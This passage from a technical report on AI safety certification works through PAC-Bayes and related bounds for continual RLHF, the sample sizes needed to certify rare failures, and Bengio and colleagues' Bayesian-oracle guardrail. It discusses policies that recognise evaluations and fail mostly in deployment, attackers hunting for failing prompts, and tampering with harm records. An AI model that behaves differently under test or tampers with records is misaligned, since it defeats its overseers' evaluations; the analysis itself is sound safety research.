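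Replay requires storing old data, and there are limits to how far a learner can avoid this. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider a learner that sees k tasks once each, in order, and must end with an error of at most ε on all of them. They prove that for some classes of models the memory must grow in proportion to

k × d × b / ε,

where d measures the richness of the class and b is the number of bits per data point. This is true even when a single model fits every task perfectly and the learner can draw unlimited data from each task during its turn. Twice as many tasks can require twice as much memory, so learning them in sequence saves nothing over keeping a separate learner for each.

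The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know, while studying an early task, which details will matter later. The proof turns this into a communication problem among three people. Alice has the early tasks and sends a message to Bob, who has the last one. Bob then sends a message to Charlie, who must label a new data point using only that message. Alice doesn't know which details Charlie will need, so either she or Bob must send a lot of information.

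Making c passes over the tasks reduces the factor k/ε to about (k/ε)^(2/c), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten tasks and an error of 0.1, four passes reduce it from 100 to 10. A company that stores all its comparisons can make as many passes as it likes, so for RLHF the result mainly supports keeping the old data.

### Guarantees for tasks not yet seen

Lifelong-learning bounds aim to bound the risk on the next task before any of its data arrive. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) assumes that tasks are i.i.d. draws from a fixed "task environment". The learner uses the observed tasks to choose a distribution over priors, and the theorem bounds the average risk on a new task from the same environment when the learner starts from a prior drawn from that distribution.

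The bound has one complexity term for the environment, which shrinks with the number of tasks, and one for learning within each task, which shrinks with the amount of data per task. If each round of RLHF is a task, ten rounds provide only ten data points about the environment, however many comparisons each contains. At 95% confidence, the theorem's environment term is 1.2 for ten rounds even if the learner's distribution over priors never changes, so the bound is vacuous. Getting this term down to 0.1 would take about 1,450 rounds. A better choice of constant in the proof would reduce the ten-round term to 0.43, which is still too large to be useful.

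Rounds of RLHF are not independent, since each policy is trained from the previous one. *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) relaxes the assumption that tasks are independent and identically distributed in two ways. The first allows dependent tasks from a fixed environment and uses dependency graphs to account for the dependence. The second lets the environment change and bounds the performance of a transfer procedure, a fixed recipe for using the previous task's data to help with the current task. It also allows the previous task's posterior to serve as the prior.

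The theorem's central assumption is that the expected performance of each recipe doesn't change over time. This holds in the toy example, where the data rotate by 30 degrees between tasks, and a recipe that rotates the old data by the same angle before training on the old and new data works equally well every time. The simulated RLHF loop doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the same recipe produced less over-optimisation in later rounds. The theorem also needs many tasks, since its confidence term for the environment is 1.4 with ten.

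*Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) presents an algorithm that keeps only the N most recent tasks in memory and updates a shared distribution over policies after every N tasks. The algorithm replaces a fixed prior with one that evolves as tasks arrive.

### Recertification

No published bound appears to cover the next round of a language model's continual fine-tuning without assuming something about how the data source will change. The alternative is to collect fresh labels in every round and test the finished model on them, as in the held-out calculation for checkable answers. This gives a guarantee for the current model on the current source, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

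For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, one round needs 3,745 comparisons, each on a different prompt. If the certificates for ten rounds must all hold at that confidence, each round needs 6,623 comparisons, or about 66,000 in total, which is twice the number of prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the InstructGPT reward model. After each test, the developer can add the comparisons to the next round's training data.

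Testing for forgetting can require fewer labels because the old tasks don't change, so the developer can reuse one test set for each. However, if the results influence later training, the later models are no longer independent of the test set. A simple precaution is to reveal only whether each model passed. Over ten rounds, the pass-or-fail results can lead to at most 1,023 different models, provided nothing else about the test set influences training. With 10,000 test comparisons, a bound that covers all of these models has a margin of 2.2 percentage points. Ten separate test sets of the same size would reduce the margin to 1.6 points but require ten times as many labels.

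A certificate for a reward model is out of date as soon as the developer starts training the policy against it. Testing the reward model on the new policy's responses can show whether its errors distorted the training, but only afterwards. A certificate for a finished policy lasts longer because, if the policy's weights stay fixed, only changes in the prompts and in people's judgements can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the developer certifies that people reject at most 5% of the policy's responses, and the combined drift is at most 0.02 per month. The bound rises to 7% after one month and 17% after six, unless the developer tests the policy again.

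## What an average-case guarantee says about safety

Even if the labels match what people want, the prompts are independent, and the developer has a valid, tight certificate for the finished policy, the certificate only bounds average performance. A policy that performs well on average can still do serious harm.

### Averages hide rare failures

Suppose policy A always earns a true reward of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Policy B earns 0.90, except that one in every 1,000 responses is disastrous and earns 0. B's average is about 0.899, so B would rank higher under a certificate for expected reward. Such a certificate could rule out a disaster rate above one in a million only if the certified average were at least 0.999999.

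It is better to give serious failures their own loss, equal to 1 if one occurs and 0 otherwise, and certify their rate separately. A larger penalty for them in the ordinary loss doesn't solve the problem, because it also widens the margin. If the penalty is 1,000 times that for an ordinary bad answer, the 1.2-point margin from 10,000 test cases becomes 12 times the ordinary penalty.

If 1% of responses are unsafe, a safety monitor that calls everything safe misses every unsafe response but has an error rate of only 1%. A developer can avoid this problem by computing the bound on unsafe responses alone, but only 3,000 of 300,000 labelled responses would then count. For a monitor fixed in advance, the bound's margin above the measured error rate would rise from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

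### Certifying one failure in a million

Let p be the rate of serious failures for a policy fixed in advance. The chance that n independent test cases reveal no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn). To conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most one in a million, the developer needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5% at p = 10⁻⁶:

n = ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million.

All 3 million cases need labels, and none can be a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of cases needed to 4.7 million, and allowing ten raises it to 17 million.

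The number is far higher if the same cases also trained the policy. The mathematics adapter in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* takes 7,726 bits, or 5,355 nats. Suppose an adapter of that size caused no serious failures on its training data. The bound divides the 5% failure probability among all possible adapters in proportion to their prior probabilities, so this adapter's share is 0.05 × 2⁻⁷⁷²⁶. The developer then needs

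n = (5,355 + 3) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.4 billion cases,

about 1,800 times as many as for a fixed policy. Even an 80-bit adapter would need 58 million.

These figures use the exact probability of seeing no failures. The binary-kl form gives almost the same results, but the square-root form would require 1.5 trillion cases for the fixed policy and 2.7 quadrillion for the trained one.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. If a judge model labels the cases and misses half of the serious failures, 3 million clean results support a limit no lower than two in a million on the serious failure rate. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still have 100 serious failures a day.

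### Prompts that an attacker chooses

The certificate assumes prompts are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses them. A limit of one in a million bounds the share of ordinary prompts that cause a failure, not how hard those prompts are to find. If the failure rate is at that limit, an attacker who automatically tries a million ordinary prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse or share it. An attacker who learns from each attempt may need far fewer attempts.

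Against such an attacker, the developer needs a limit on the worst-case loss, the highest loss on any prompt. The worst-case loss can be 1 even when the average loss is one in a million. Random testing can't rule this out when the number of possible prompts is extremely large.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on worst-case protection. It considers a guardrail that checks every program an AI agent tries to run. A sound guardrail blocks every dangerous program, and a complete one blocks only dangerous programs. If danger depends on what a program does when it runs, no algorithm can be both sound and complete, because it would have to decide correctly whether any possible program is dangerous, which computability theory shows is impossible. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, since infinitely many programs do the same dangerous thing.

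The theorem still allows a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. For example, a developer could permit only programs simple enough to check. An average-case certificate instead avoids the impossibility result by tolerating a small rate of mistakes.

### Test prompts and deployment prompts

Even without attackers, test results carry over to deployment only if the test and deployment prompts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Suppose a developer tests a fixed policy on n cases and then deploys it on N more. If there are any failures, each is equally likely to occur at any position in the combined set, so the chance that all of them occur in deployment is at most N/(n + N). With 19 million tests and 1 million deployed cases, the chance that the policy passes every test and then fails in deployment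 is at most 5%.

This argument does not hold if the policy can distinguish tests from deployment and behaves differently in each. The comparison has to include all of the policy's input, such as file names and available tools. Suppose a classifier could identify test and deployment prompts with 90% accuracy each. A policy that failed exactly when the classifier predicted "deployment" would fail on 10% of the tests and 90% of the deployed cases.

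thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations than its predecessor showed. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of this kind in an older model, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

If a policy recognises 90% of tests as tests and never fails those, the measured failure rate will be a tenth of the rate in deployment. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Labelling a random sample of real use would reveal it, but only after some of the failures had happened.

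### A bound for each decision

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al.) also starts from a Bayesian posterior, but it bounds the probability of harm from each proposed action instead of bounding an average.

For i.i.d. data, their guardrail uses the harm estimate of the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 60% and predicts a 10% chance of harm, while a rival has 30% and predicts 40%. The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate of 40% instead of the true 10%.

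Earlier in the process, the guardrail can be wrong. If the true theory has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts a 10% chance, the products of these probabilities are 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the rival. The guardrail uses the rival's estimate because its product is larger, so it puts the risk at 10% when it is really 50%.

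The proof for dependent data tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. With each new observation, Bayes' rule multiplies W by

(the observation's average probability under the posterior) / (its probability under the true theory).

The observation comes from the true theory, so averaging this ratio cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average. Ville's inequality, also used for the PAC-Bayes bounds that hold at any sample size, then limits the chance that W ever becomes large. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability.

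The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept theories always include the true one, so the highest harm prediction among them is an upper limit on the true risk. This guarantee covers every decision at once, even when the agent's actions influence the data.

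### The cost of caution

The exploding slot machine from the introduction shows how serious this can be. Each of its ten arms has a known list of features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold equal to the expected average reward of the best arm, so each pull of an arm with exactly that average has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

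The guarantee requires an α of about 1 in 20,000 here, so a wrong list stays in consideration until the data favour the true list by a factor of about 20,000, or 9.9 nats. If the two lists predict average rewards one point apart for an arm, each pull of that arm provides 0.5 nats of evidence on average. Ruling out one wrong list therefore takes about 20 pulls of that arm, most of an episode. This helps explain why the guardrail rejected nearly every arm when α was close to zero.

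Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the harm predictions over the posterior, with sometimes more explosions and sometimes fewer. But the guarantee is vacuous for any α above about 0.001. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

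Small risks also add up over many decisions. With a limit of 10% per pull, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions. If every pull carried a 10% risk, 93% of full episodes would end in an explosion. Keeping the total risk per episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull, and keeping it below 5% over a million decisions would require a limit of about 1 in 20 million per decision.

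### Assumptions compared

| | PAC-Bayes certificate | Bayesian-oracle bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Average loss | Probability of harm from each action |
| Data | i.i.d. in the standard theorem | May be dependent |
| True theory among the candidates | Not required | Required, with enough prior probability |
| What the developer must calculate | Training loss and parameter KL | Posterior probabilities of theories, and the harm each predicts |

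The Bayesian-oracle bound can cover a kind of harm that has never happened, because a theory can predict that harm from other evidence, so the bound may not need millions of labelled cases to give a low estimate of a rare risk. But the developer has to assume that one of the candidate theories is true.

Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show what can happen when the prior excludes the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one theory to near-certainty in the other. If heads means harm, the guardrail will at times all but rule out the 60% theory and estimate the risk at about 40% when it is really 50%.

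The developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ = 5%, a rival with the same prior probability stays in consideration until the data favour the true theory by about 696 nats. A PAC-Bayes bound also gets looser as description length grows, but it uses the description length of the trained model, which the developer can measure, rather than that of the true theory, which nobody knows.

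*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the central assumption, that the true theory is among the candidates, can't be checked independently. Checking it would mean verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of the original safety problem. This objection is serious for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for a closed system whose designers can list every possibility. The note goes a little too far in saying that the bound has no approximate fallback when the assumption fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. However, those theories could predict the data well and still underestimate harm.

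The cautious approach has one advantage over a PAC-Bayes certificate when harm goes unrecorded, because the certificate covers only the recorded labels. One theory might predict harm while another predicts recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two, so a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

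### The 2026 follow-up

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI design, describes the follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, as a formal safety case. The paper analyzes how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with giving no predictions.

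Suppose we group predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, this probability would be at most one in a million.

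Neither number can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a probability of 1% and the errors are independent, the probability that all 10,000 occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a network's errors are often correlated. If they all came from one mistake, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, their joint probability could be close to 1%.

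They expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so nothing directly favours dangerous predictors. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Random networks almost never have a low training loss, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands, which matter most.

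The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial queries or harm from mistakes caused by too little data. Its safety argument requires the further assumption that many individually acceptable predictions from the exact posterior don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

### More modest uses

Average-case bounds are more useful for ordinary engineering decisions, such as judging whether a model has overfitted. Suppose a reward model gets 20% of its training comparisons wrong and 25% of 10,000 held-out comparisons wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, its risk is at least 23.8% with 95% confidence, so it does worse on new data than on its training data. A PAC-Bayes bound instead limits how large that gap can be.

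Developers can also compare two finished models on the same test cases. Suppose the models differ in accuracy on 600 of 10,000 comparisons, with the first right on 350 and the second on 250. Their error rates are one percentage point apart, which is less than the 1.2-point margin on either one. But if the models were equally good, the first would be right on 350 or more of the 600 less than 0.01% of the time. Comparing PAC-Bayes bounds is less reliable because a better model can have a longer description, as LLaMA2-70B did.

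A bound can also help a developer decide how much data to collect. In three of the four tasks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the limited number of prompts lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points, and compressing the teacher into a small student lowered it by another 6 to 11. For mathematics, quadrupling the prompts to about 1.8 million would cut the description-length penalty from 8.6 to 4.3 points. The extra prompts would not recover the accuracy lost in compression, so a developer might gain more by improving the student.
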